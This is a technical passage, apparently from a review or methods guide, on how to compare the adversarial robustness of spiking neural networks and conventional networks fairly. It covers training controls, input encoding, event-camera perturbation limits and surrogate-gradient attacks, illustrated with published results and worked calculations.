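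They also left bias terms out of both networks, because biases make thresholds harder to set during conversion. That ruled out batch normalization, which standardizes each layer's inputs across a batch of images, so they used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The layers matched only because the ANN lacked components that ANNs normally have. An ANN with batch normalization might have done better or worse against the same SNN.

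Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, kept batch normalization in both networks. Their SNN computes the mean and variance over time steps as well as images, so batch normalization works differently in the two networks.

### Clean accuracy

The networks should also be about equally accurate on clean images. Otherwise, which one appears more robust can depend on the measure, as it did for VGG11 in 2020. Lin and Sengupta report the loss as a percentage of clean accuracy, which has the same problem. By that measure, a network that falls from 60% to 36% loses less (40%) than one that falls from 90% to 45% (50%), even though it ends up less accurate.

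Equal clean accuracy is especially important when comparing networks trained to resist attacks, since that training usually lowers clean accuracy as it raises accuracy under attack. Schmolli and colleagues trained ANNs on adversarial examples, removed 90% of the weights, converted the result to SNNs and trained those further. When they raised the perturbation limit in the ANN's training from 2/255 to 8/255, the SNN's clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%, but its accuracy under PGD rose from 26.1% to 40.0%. If two networks differ by a few points in clean accuracy, they may therefore differ only in how strongly they were trained to resist attacks. A tester can check this by training each network at several strengths and comparing their curves of accuracy under attack against clean accuracy.

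### What the 2020 Purdue recipe left unmatched

Sharmin and colleagues matched the layers closely, but the training of their ANN and directly trained SNN differed in almost every respect.

| | ANN | Directly trained SNN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Converted from a trained ANN |
| Epochs | 200 (250 for VGG11) | 15 more after conversion |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Adam |
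| Initial learning rate | 0.1 for VGG5, 0.05 for ResNet20 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Time steps | None | 100 for VGG5, 200 for the others |
| Leak factor | None | 0.99 |

Here, SGD with momentum applies one learning rate to all weights, while Adam adapts the step size for each weight. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and smaller weights limit how far a perturbation can shift a neuron's weighted sum. The SNN's nominal weight decay was five times the ANN's, but the setting works differently in the two optimizers and may have had little effect over 15 epochs at such a low learning rate.

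The converted SNN spikes but has the same weights as the ANN, and it stayed within 0.4 points of the ANN in every main transfer test, so spiking alone, at 2,500 time steps, made almost no difference. Unlike the converted SNN, the directly trained SNN had extra training, far fewer time steps and a leak, and any of these could explain its lead.

The comparison lacks an ANN with the same extra training. This ANN would start from the same trained weights and get another 15 epochs of Adam with the SNN's learning rate and weight decay. If this raised the VGG5 ANN's accuracy under transfer PGD from 9.3% to about the SNN's 16.0%, spiking would not be needed to explain the difference. Extra training could have this effect without making a network more robust, by moving its weights away from those of the ANN used to generate the attack.

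Schmolli and colleagues' results show how much the starting weights can matter. They tested VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed, using Auto-PGD at 8/255 and attacking the SNNs through several surrogate gradients. SNNs with random starting weights kept 8.8% or 7.1% accuracy, depending on which connections they had. The SNN that started from the robust ANN's weights kept 21.1%, and the ANN itself kept 19.3%. The SNN's starting weights therefore determined whether it did better or worse than the ANN. Here, too, the converted SNN received another 80 epochs of adversarial training, and no ANN received the same extra training. The SNN's small lead also appeared only at the largest perturbation limit. At 2/255, the ANN kept 79.5% and the SNN 62.6%.

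### Time steps and leak

Sharmin and colleagues attributed the directly trained SNN's advantage to its few time steps and its leak, and tested each factor with VGG5 on CIFAR-10. To test the effect of time steps, they trained SNNs with 50, 75, 100 and 150 steps and reduced the input pixels to 4 bits, or 16 levels. Cutting the steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under transfer FGSM by about five points and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5%. Converted SNNs hardly changed between 300 and 2,000 steps. Their accuracy rose from about 21% to 28% only when the group reduced the input from 4 bits to 2, and it stayed comparable to that of an ANN with the same coarse input. Coarser pixel values, not spikes, therefore explain the converted SNNs' gain.

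In the second test, lowering the leak factor to 0.95 raised accuracy by three to six points under transfer FGSM and PGD, while clean accuracy varied by about two points. The explanation offered is that leaky neurons fire less. With leak factor $\beta$, a constant input and a threshold $r$ times as large as that input, the potential reaches the threshold after $n$ steps, where

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{\log \beta}{\log\left[1 - r(1-\beta)\right]}.$$

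For $r = 5$, the neuron needs about 5.1 steps per spike at $\beta = 0.99$, 5.6 at 0.95 and 8.5 at 0.85. At 0.8 it never fires, because the leak cancels the input before the potential reaches the threshold. Weak inputs, and small perturbations to them, then have no effect on the next layer.

Both experiments used transfer attacks, and the images for the leak test came from an ANN. An SNN with few time steps or a strong leak behaves less like an ANN, so ANN-crafted images may fool it less often even if its true robustness is the same. White-box results do not show the same pattern. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained SNNs on adversarial examples and then attacked them. The table gives the percentage success rate of their strongest attack at 8/255. The rankings are the same whether the rate is calculated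 over all images or only those classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Neuron | Time steps | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LIF | 4 | 78.7 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIF | 8 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | IF (no leak) | 4 | 77.2 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIF | 4 | 51.9 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIF | 8 | 51.9 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | IF (no leak) | 4 | 48.3 | 91.2 |

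The SNNs with more time steps were harder to fool on both datasets, the opposite of the Purdue result. The leaky network did slightly better than the one without a leak on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. These results make it hard to claim that few time steps or a leak protect SNNs in general, but they do not refute the Purdue results, because the networks differ in their training, layers and input encoding.

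### Threshold and time window

An SNN has settings that an ANN lacks, and choosing them well can itself produce an advantage. In *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) trained spiking versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST handwritten digits. They varied the firing threshold and the time window (the number of time steps), and ran white-box PGD on every SNN with at least 70% clean accuracy.

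Two SNNs with similar clean accuracy could differ greatly in robustness to attack. With a threshold of 0.25 and 56 steps, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% at $\epsilon = 1$. With a threshold of 0.75 and 72 steps, the SNN started at 97% and lost 6%. The best setting (threshold 1, 48 steps) beat the corresponding ANN by up to 85%, while an SNN with a threshold of 2.25 and 56 steps did worse than the ANN. El-Allami and colleagues concluded that SNNs are inherently robust, but only with suitable settings.

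The 85% figure compares the best of many SNNs with a single ANN. A fair search would also have varied the ANN's settings and chosen the best network of each kind using images kept out of the final comparison. The paper gives no unit for $\epsilon$, so the size of the perturbations is unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 on each value lets an attacker turn any digit into any other, and no classifier could withstand that. Many people divide MNIST pixel values by their standard deviation of about 0.31. In that case, $\epsilon = 1$ would be about 0.31 on the original scale, a common limit for this dataset.

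There is also reason to doubt that the threshold affects robustness directly. The neuron in the earlier example has a threshold of 1 and a weighted input of 0.7. Tripling its weights and threshold would triple its potential at every step, so it would fire at the same steps as before. Doing this throughout an SNN without biases would leave the network's answer to each image, and therefore its true robust accuracy, unchanged. But the arctangent surrogate's values at the four steps would change from 0.53, 0.98, 0.14 and 0.74 to 0.11, 0.82, 0.02 and 0.24. The attack would then depend mostly on the second step and could find different perturbations. A threshold can still influence what a network learns, but part of its measured effect on robustness may come from its effect on the attack.

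The same ambiguity affects *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, which presents a training method that improves accuracy under attack and leaves 40% fewer neurons close to their thresholds. Small input changes can easily flip these neurons between firing and not firing, so having fewer of them could make a network more robust. But the surrogate gradient is also largest near the threshold, so having fewer neurons there also gives the attack less gradient to follow.

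### When both networks are adversarially trained

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. At every training step, an attack perturbs the images and the network learns to classify the perturbed versions. For weights $w$, the goal is

$$\min_{w} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_w(x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In practice, people approximate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD. An SNN's gradient is only an estimate, so the same number of steps tends to produce weaker adversarial examples for an SNN than for an ANN. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* describes 5 to 10 PGD steps with the surrogate gradient used in training as typical for SNNs, and calls this "far from optimal".

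In a second paper from the same group, *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained SNN on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 45.0% under ten-step PGD but only 32.7% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. PGD therefore failed on at least 12.3% of the test images even though an adversarial example existed within that limit. Training on examples from a similar attack would leave many of these weaknesses in place.

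Using the same adversarial training recipe on both networks can therefore distort the comparison in two directions. Weak adversarial examples in training leave the SNN less robust than it could be. If the tester attacks it through the same surrogate gradient, the attack misses some of the same weaknesses, and the SNN looks more robust than it is. Training can make this second problem worse, because a network can lower its loss on the perturbed images either by becoming robust or by making the surrogate gradient useless to the attack.

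Describing both networks as adversarially trained therefore means only that they went through a similar procedure, and sometimes not even that. Schmolli and colleagues used ten-step PGD for their ANNs and a single step from a random start for their SNNs. The choice of method also has a large effect when only SNNs are compared. *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* compares seven kinds of adversarial training on the same SNN architecture with four time steps. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks ranged from 26.6% to 41.2%, depending on the training method. This 14.6-point range is more than twice the largest difference between the ANN and the directly trained SNN in the main Purdue results.

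The paper's own scheme treats each time step as a separate sub-network with its own output. It picks one step at random, crafts an example that changes that step's predicted probabilities as much as possible, and trains all the steps to keep their probabilities close to those for the clean image. On CIFAR-10, this raised worst-case accuracy to 36.4%, from 26.9% with ordinary adversarial training. An ANN has no time steps, so it cannot use the scheme in the same form. The nearest counterpart is TRADES, which also penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities and gave the SNN 34.7%. If a tester trained the SNN with the new scheme and the ANN with TRADES, about 1.7 points of any SNN lead could come from the training method.

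### Learning rules

Local learning rules change SNN training more radically, by replacing some or all of backpropagation with signals that are easier to compute on a chip. Lin and Sengupta tested three of them. Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random matrices, direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer, and local error training gives every layer its own loss. SNNs trained with these rules looked more robust than those trained with backpropagation, largely because of the weak attack already described.

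Lin and Sengupta's most useful result for comparing ANNs and SNNs is that ANNs trained with the same rules showed the same pattern. Without those ANNs, a reader might have attributed an effect of the learning rule to spiking neurons. But the rules also differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy for SNNs without recurrent connections ranged from 74.5% with backpropagation to 63.2% with local error training, and the networks used 5 to 13 time steps.

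Lin and Sengupta also found ANNs more vulnerable than SNNs to their stronger version of FGSM, and attributed this to the discrete activity of SNNs. The two kinds of network had similar clean accuracy (74.4% and 74.5% with backpropagation). But the backpropagation ANN trained for 100 epochs and the SNN for 200, with different batch sizes, so training length remains a possible cause of the difference in vulnerability.

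### The precedent of transformers and convolutional networks

Computer vision researchers have had a similar dispute about vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Early studies found them more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs). Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies had compared a CNN of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of 86 million, and had trained the two differently.

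Bai and colleagues chose a transformer and a CNN with about 22 and 25 million parameters, trained each for 100 epochs on ImageNet, and got almost the same clean accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). After adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255, the transformer had 40.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 32.3% for the CNN. They then gave the CNN parts of the transformer's training recipe. Switching to its optimizer made the adversarial training collapse, and adding its strong data augmentation made it unstable. But replacing the CNN's ReLU with the transformer's smoother activation function, GELU, raised the CNN's accuracy under attack to 40.3%, the same as the transformer's.

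Using the same training recipe for both networks would not have been fair either. When Bai and colleagues trained the transformer with the CNN's recipe, its accuracy under PGD dropped to 31.9% and its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Each network needs a recipe that suits it, and comparable effort should go into finding each one. The GELU result is especially relevant to SNNs because their activation function is what distinguishes them from ANNs. If GELU alone can add eight points to an ANN, an SNN that beats a ReLU network may not beat ANNs in general.

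Later work has not settled whether CNNs or transformers are more robust. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes them as comparable under identical conditions. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, puts adversarially trained transformers ahead. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites work by Dingeto and Kim in which a special form of regularization also gave transformers the lead. Bai and colleagues had still found transformers better at handling changes in the kind of image, such as a new style or background, and other papers respond to that finding. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that redesigned CNNs can match or beat transformers, while *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports no clear winner.

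### Controls, in order

A series of intermediate networks can separate the properties that spiking combines. A spiking neuron can fire at most once per time step, and a tester can imitate this limit by clipping an ANN's activations at 1. Over $T$ steps, the neuron's firing rate can take only $T+1$ values, which the tester can imitate by also rounding the activations. With four steps, an input of 0.7, a threshold of 1 and no leak, a spiking neuron fires twice, for a rate of 0.5. An ANN neuron that rounds 0.7 down to the nearest quarter also returns 0.5, but it has no membrane potential or spike times.

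The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so attacking an ANN with rounded activations also requires an estimated gradient. If this ANN does as well as the SNN under attack, the SNN's advantage comes from discrete activations, or from the difficulty of attacking them, rather than from temporal dynamics.

The controls below start with the cheapest.

1. Use the same training images, augmentation, layers, shortcuts and pooling. Give both networks biases and normalization or leave them out of both, and list any extra trainable parameters in the SNN.
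2. Spend the same effort on tuning each network, including the SNN's threshold, leak and time steps and the ANN's activation function. Choose the settings on separate images that play no part in the final test.
3. Match clean accuracy to within about a point, or compare curves of clean and robust accuracy.
4. If the SNN starts from converted weights, fine-tune the original ANN for the same number of epochs with the same optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. Include an SNN trained from random weights if it reaches a similar clean accuracy.
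5. Add an ANN with clipped activations and one with clipped and rounded activations, using as many levels as the SNN has firing rates.
6. Compare the rounded ANN with an IF network, and the IF network with a LIF network. Then change the number of time steps with everything else fixed. Retrain after each change and run both white-box and transfer attacks.
7. For adversarially trained networks, run a much stronger attack on a sample of training images and record how many errors the training attack missed. If it missed more on the SNN, strengthen the SNN's training attack and train again.

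## Giving both networks the same input and the same perturbation

Matched networks can still face different attacks. A perturbation limit of 8/255 applies to the image, but many SNNs first convert the image into spikes, and noise may obscure the perturbation before it reaches the first layer. An equal $\epsilon$ is an equal threat only if the perturbation enters both networks at the same place. Whether it does depends on the SNN's input encoding for still images, and on how each network receives the events for event-camera recordings.

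### Direct encoding

With direct encoding, the SNN's first layer receives the same input values as the ANN's. If $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $W$ the first layer's weights, both layers compute $W(x+\delta)$, the ANN once and the SNN at every time step. Any later difference in the perturbation's effect comes from the networks themselves, which makes direct encoding the cleanest choice for comparing them on still images.

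Software usually copies the image once per time step before running the SNN, and the attack has to perturb the image before this copying. If it perturbs each copy separately, the attacker can change 12,288 input values for an SNN with four time steps, but only 3,072 for the ANN. The result is also no longer a single image that a tester could feed to the ANN.

The other mistake is to apply the perturbation limit to normalized pixel values. Many programs subtract the mean pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the normalized values allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image. Normalization should be part of each network, so that the attack always works on the original pixel scale.

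### How Poisson encoding blurs a perturbation

Poisson encoding gives the SNN a random preprocessing stage that the ANN lacks. A pixel value $x$ produces a spike with probability $x$ at each time step, so the variance at each step is $x(1-x)$. Over $T$ steps, the firing rate has a mean of $x$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{T}}.$$

The table applies this to a pixel value of 0.7 that an attacker raises by 8/255. The noise is the standard deviation of the spike count for the clean pixel.

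| Time steps | Expected spikes | Spikes added by the attack | Noise, in spikes | Shift divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 70 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 31 | 14 | 2.2 |

At 10 steps, the noise is almost five times as large as the shift. They are equal at about 213 steps. Sharmin and colleagues ran their converted SNNs for 2,500 steps, at which the shift is 3.4 times the noise. But they ran their directly trained SNNs for only 100 or 200 steps, at which the shift is smaller than the noise. Noise could therefore have produced some of the advantage they attributed to fewer steps.

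However, a neuron sums many pixels, which favors the attacker. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, while the attacker chooses every shift to push the sum in the same direction. With $n$ inputs of equal value and weights of equal size, the ratio in the last column is $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. A first-layer neuron that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colors has 27 inputs, which raises the ratio at 10 steps from 0.22 to 1.1. Poisson noise therefore only partly masks an adversarial perturbation.

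The amount of noise also depends on the image. The variance of the noise at each step is largest for a mid-gray pixel and zero for a black or white one. *RSC-SNN* (2024) shows that shifting a pixel of value $x$ by $\epsilon$ changes this variance to $x(1-x) + \epsilon(1-2x) - \epsilon^2$. For the pixel in the table, the variance falls from 0.210 to 0.196.

*Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (2023) compares Poisson encoding with a constant input in converted SNNs on MNIST. Poisson encoding helped slightly under a strong attack but greatly reduced accuracy, and its overall benefit was negligible. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so the encoder adds little noise to them, which may help explain the result.

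### Attacking through the encoder

An attack on a Poisson-encoded SNN has to pass the gradient back through the encoder to reach the pixels. The encoder's random comparison is another step function with no useful derivative, so attacks usually use a straight-through estimate, which passes the gradient at the spikes back to the pixels unchanged. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, justify this by noting that the encoder's average output equals its input $x$, so its derivative with respect to $x$ is 1.

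Sharmin and colleagues' attack differed slightly. It summed the gradients at the first convolutional layer over all time steps, treating the average of the spike train as the layer's input. It then passed the sum back through the layer's weights and took the sign. According to Bu and colleagues, the two procedures are mathematically equivalent and produce the same adversarial examples.

The estimate is still biased. For one pixel at one time step, the exact slope of the average loss is the average of

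$$L(\text{spike}) - L(\text{no spike}),$$

with all other spikes drawn at random. The straight-through estimate replaces this difference with the local slope at whichever outcome the encoder happened to draw. The two agree if the loss is a straight line between no spike and a spike, which is rarely true of a deep network.

The gradient is also noisy, because it changes with every new spike train. PGD uses only the sign, so noise can make it move a pixel by a full step in the wrong direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over $K$ draws:

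$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(s_k), y\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th spike train drawn for the same image. Suppose a pixel's true slope is 1 and the estimates from single draws follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then gives the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging 2 draws reduces this to 32%, 10 draws to 15% and 100 draws to 0.04%. Averaging removes only the noise, so the biases of the straight-through estimate and the surrogate gradient remain however many draws the tester uses.

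Testers differ widely in how many draws they average for each gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* describes an attack that uses two. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues used 10 in each of 50 iterations, or 500 gradient computations per image.

Bu and colleagues reduced the noise in another way, by running the SNN for more time steps while crafting the attack, then returning to the original number for the test. Doubling the steps from 16 to 32 raised the success rate of their FGSM attack from 58.0% to 60.5%. This takes less compute than running many separate draws at higher precision, but it optimizes the attack against an SNN that runs for more steps than the one tested.

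### How much robustness Poisson encoding adds

SNNs with Poisson encoding usually look harder to fool but make more mistakes on clean images. Wang and colleagues compared adversarially trained SNNs with four time steps. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 71.8% with Poisson encoding, about seven points lower than with direct encoding. The strongest attack at 8/255 succeeded 63.6% of the time with Poisson encoding and 88.4% with direct encoding. Robust accuracy was therefore 36% with Poisson encoding and 12% with direct encoding if these rates cover all test images, or 26% and 9% if they cover only images that the network first classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy with Poisson encoding was 45.0%, also about seven points lower than with direct encoding, and the strongest attack succeeded 81.2% of the time, 12 points less often.

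Bu and colleagues found a larger gap in SNNs without adversarial training, but their results suggest that the attack on the Poisson-encoded SNN was weak. With 16 time steps and direct encoding, five-step PGD based on an ordinary surrogate gradient fooled a VGG-11 SNN on 99.4% of images. (The direct-encoding rates appear to exclude images that the network already misclassified, since they otherwise don't correspond to whole numbers of images.) With Poisson encoding, PGD succeeded on only 51.9%, less than the 55.0% for a single FGSM step, even though PGD should be the stronger attack. They do not mention averaging over draws for these tests, and noisy gradients may have sent some of the later PGD steps in wrong directions.

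*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies the randomness more finely. Its encoder rounds each pixel value $x$ randomly up or down to a multiple of $1/N$, with probabilities that keep the average at $x$. For $N=2$, a value of 0.7 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The variance at each step is at most $1/(4N^2)$. Setting $N=1$ gives Poisson encoding, and a very large $N$ approaches direct encoding.

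The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of VGG-11 SNNs with eight time steps on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. None of the networks had adversarial training. The transfer images came from a separately trained SNN with direct encoding.

| Encoding | Clean | White-box PGD, 50 steps | White-box Auto-PGD, 10 steps | Transfer PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
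| Random rounding, $N=2$ | 87.4 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 62.7 |
| Poisson | 81.7 | 14.7 | 29.1 | 62.9 |

All three SNNs have spiking neurons, but the one with direct encoding kept no accuracy under white-box PGD, so the apparent robustness of the other two depends on their random input. The size of this apparent robustness depends heavily on the protocol. Poisson encoding led direct encoding by 14.7 points under white-box PGD and by 55.5 points under transfer PGD. Some of the larger gap probably arises because the source network also used direct encoding, which made it more similar to the direct-encoding target than to the Poisson one.

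The white-box figures may still overstate the benefit of randomness. For the SNN with $N=2$, ten steps of Auto-PGD left 16.8% accuracy and ten steps of ordinary PGD left 9.4%, although Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack. Auto-PGD compares losses to decide when to halve its step size and where to restart. With random inputs, these comparisons are unreliable because the loss changes from one run to the next and can improve by chance. Ten steps were also too few for ordinary PGD, since increasing the number to 50 lowered accuracy by another three points.

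### Giving the ANN the same noise

To separate the effect of spiking from the effect of random input, the ANN needs the same noise:

1. Run the Poisson encoder on the image for the SNN's number of time steps, and average the spikes over time.
2. Train the ANN on these noisy averages, with new draws each time it sees an image.
3. Attack it through the encoder with the same straight-through estimate and the same number of EOT draws as the SNN.
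4. Test both networks on new draws that the attack has not used, and report the average accuracy over several of them.

The averages have the same rounding and noise as the SNN's input. The 4-bit input that Sharmin and colleagues gave their ANN controls only for coarse pixel values, because the rounding was not random. An ANN that processes each binary spike frame separately and averages its outputs would match the SNN even more closely, because each frame has the full noise of a single step.

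Adding an SNN with direct encoding lets a tester separate the effect of spiking from the effect of noise. Suppose that under attack the plain ANN keeps 5% accuracy, the SNN with direct encoding 7%, the noisy ANN 18% and the Poisson-encoded SNN 20%. Noise then adds 13 points and spiking adds 2. A tester who compared only the plain ANN with the Poisson-encoded SNN would attribute all 15 points to spiking.

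### Event cameras and the limits on events

An event camera records changes in brightness instead of taking complete pictures at regular intervals. When the brightness at a pixel changes, the pixel sends a signal, called an event, with the time and direction of the change. Software then sorts the events into time bins. For each pixel, direction and bin, a binary grid records whether any event occurred, and an integer grid records how many. SNNs usually take the bins in order as time steps, while ANNs usually take one or a few frames made by adding up the events.

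A limit on pixel values does not carry over easily to such data. For integer grids, researchers often reuse the L-infinity norm and limit the change in each count. For binary grids, they usually limit how many cells the attacker may flip, which adds or removes events. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, instead let the attacker move existing events in time without creating or deleting any. No two events from the same pixel and direction may end up in the same bin of a binary grid. They use three limits:

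- the number of bins by which any single event may move
- the total number of bins by which all events together may move
- the number of events that may move at all

Suppose a pixel has events in bins 2, 5 and 6, and the attacker moves them to bins 3, 5 and 8. The largest single move is two bins, the total shift is three bins, and two events have moved. Under a limit on flipped cells, the same change would count as four flips, because two cells became empty and two became occupied.

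The attack gives every event a set of scores for its possible new bins and turns the scores into probabilities. In the forward pass, it goes through the possible moves from most to least probable and makes each one that fits the limit and leads to a free bin. This choice has no derivative, so the backward pass uses a smooth version that spreads each event over the bins according to its probabilities. A PGD-style step then updates the scores.

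The next table gives white-box attack success rates in percent for a VGG-style SNN on DVS-Gesture with ten time bins. DVS-Gesture is a set of recordings of hand and arm gestures, and the rates cover only the recordings that the SNN classified correctly before the attack.

| Limit | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 bins per event | 100 | 85.0 |
| 8,000 bins in total | 98.5 | 55.0 |
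| 4,000 moved events | 98.9 | 67.4 |

Moving 4,000 events changes only 2.45% of the events in an average DVS-Gesture recording. The success rates depend on the attack's design as well as the SNN. For example, when Yu and colleagues used the smooth version in the forward pass too, success on the binary grid under the total-shift limit fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

A limit counted in bins or events becomes stricter as the recording is divided into more time bins. Shifting an event by one bin moves it by a tenth of the recording when there are ten bins, but by a fortieth when there are 40. Finer bins also leave more occupied cells in a binary grid, so a fixed number of moves affects a smaller share of them. When the number of bins rose from ten to 40, attack success on the binary grid fell from 98.5% to 29.1% under the total-shift limit and from 98.9% to 13.3% under the limit on moved events. Testers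 should therefore report time shifts in milliseconds and event changes as a share of all events.

### When frame-level and event-level results are not comparable

Yu and colleagues tested only SNNs, so their success rates don't show whether ANNs would do better. An ANN that receives all the events summed into a single frame would be immune, because moving events in time doesn't change the sums. An SNN that received the same frame through direct encoding would also be immune, since the protection comes from discarding the timing and doesn't depend on the type of neuron.

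Bu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both attacked SNNs on CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, but they allowed different perturbations. Bu and colleagues changed each value in the preprocessed frames by up to 0.02, and FGSM fooled the SNN about 60% of the time. Yu and colleagues used the integer version of the dataset and let each event move by one bin, and their attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of recordings. These figures do not show which SNN is weaker, because neither attack can produce the other's perturbations. If the software divides event counts by 20, for example, a limit of 0.02 allows a change of up to 0.4 events, but real recordings contain only whole events.

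The two papers also seem to disagree about how much timing matters. Bu and colleagues randomly reordered each neuron's output spikes in their CIFAR10-DVS network. Accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%, so they concluded that the network used very little timing information. Yu and colleagues changed the timing of the input events in other networks and fooled nearly all of them. Both results can be right, because a network may tolerate random changes in timing but fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

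A comparison between an ANN and an SNN on event data is fair if both receive the same grid and the same perturbation limit applies to that grid. The ANN takes the time bins as separate input channels. If each network needs its own preprocessing, the limit has to apply to the original events, and each attack has to work through the preprocessing of the network it targets. A frame-level result for one network and an event-level result for the other can't be used to rank the two, even if both papers give the limit as $\epsilon$.

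## Computing a spiking network's input gradient

A white-box attack on an SNN needs a gradient at the input. Most gradient attacks on SNNs extend FGSM and PGD, as Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*. The attack loop is therefore the same as for an ANN given the same image and perturbation limit. The gradient estimator has to supply a slope for neurons whose output jumps between 0 and 1, and a rule for combining the time steps. A tester can change the estimator without changing the network.

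### Backpropagation through time

Most testers compute the input gradient with the same method that trained the SNN, backpropagation through time with the same surrogate gradient. Papers on attacks call this STBP (spatio-temporal backpropagation) because the gradient travels back through both layers and time steps.

Let $g(x)$ be the surrogate slope of a neuron whose potential is $x$ away from the threshold, and let $\delta^l[t]$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the potentials in layer $l$ at step $t$. The attack starts at the last layer and the last time step and works backwards:

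$$\delta^l[t] = g\big(U^l[t]-\theta\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial S^l[t]} + \beta\,\delta^l[t+1], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial S^{l-1}[t]} = (W^l)^\top \delta^l[t].$$

The first term covers the effect of a potential on the spike at the same step. The second covers the part of the potential that survives the leak and affects later steps. With direct encoding, the pixels enter the first layer at every step, so the input gradient is the sum

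$$\nabla_x L = \sum_t (W^1)^\top \delta^1[t].$$

This version ignores the reset. To include it, the tester replaces $\beta$ with $\beta - \theta\, g(U^l[t]-\theta)$, because a higher potential also makes a spike, and thus a subtraction, more likely. Programs differ in whether they include this term, and it can change the gradient substantially. For example, the neuron from the first section has a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a constant weighted input of 0.7. Its arctangent slopes at the four steps are 0.53, 0.98, 0.14 and 0.74. To estimate how the number of spikes changes with the weighted input, the attacker computes $\delta$ from step 4 back to step 1 and adds the values. Without the reset, they are 0.74, 0.52, 1.23 and 1.15, for a total of 3.6 spikes per unit of input. With the reset, they are 0.74, 0.41, 0.78 and 0.51, for a total of 2.4. The exact slope at 0.7 is zero, because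 the neuron spikes once in the four steps at any constant weighted input above 0.533 and up to 0.8.

STBP relies on the surrogate approximating the step function reasonably well at every neuron and time step. Bu and colleagues point out that the STBP gradient can vanish or explode as it propagates back through layers and time steps. STBP also needs a lot of memory because it stores every neuron's membrane potential at every time step.

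### Surrogate shapes and their sharpness

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues define a surrogate as a function that is symmetric around the threshold, never increases with distance from the threshold, and has an area of 1 under its curve. Its integral is a smoothed version of the step function. Increasing the sharpness parameter $\alpha$ makes the surrogate narrower and taller, which brings the integral closer to the true step.

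They measure the cost of sharpness with the gradient-vanishing degree,

$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt,$$

which is the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. If $G$ is near 1, almost all of the bump lies between the neuron and the threshold, and the neuron gets almost no gradient. For the exact derivative of the step, $G$ is 1 at every distance above zero.

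The table compares five common shapes at $\alpha = 2$. The last two columns are for a neuron whose potential is 0.6 below the threshold.

| Shape | $g(x)$ | Slope at the threshold | Slope at 0.6 | $G$ at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | $\frac{\alpha}{2[1+(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x)^2]}$ | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
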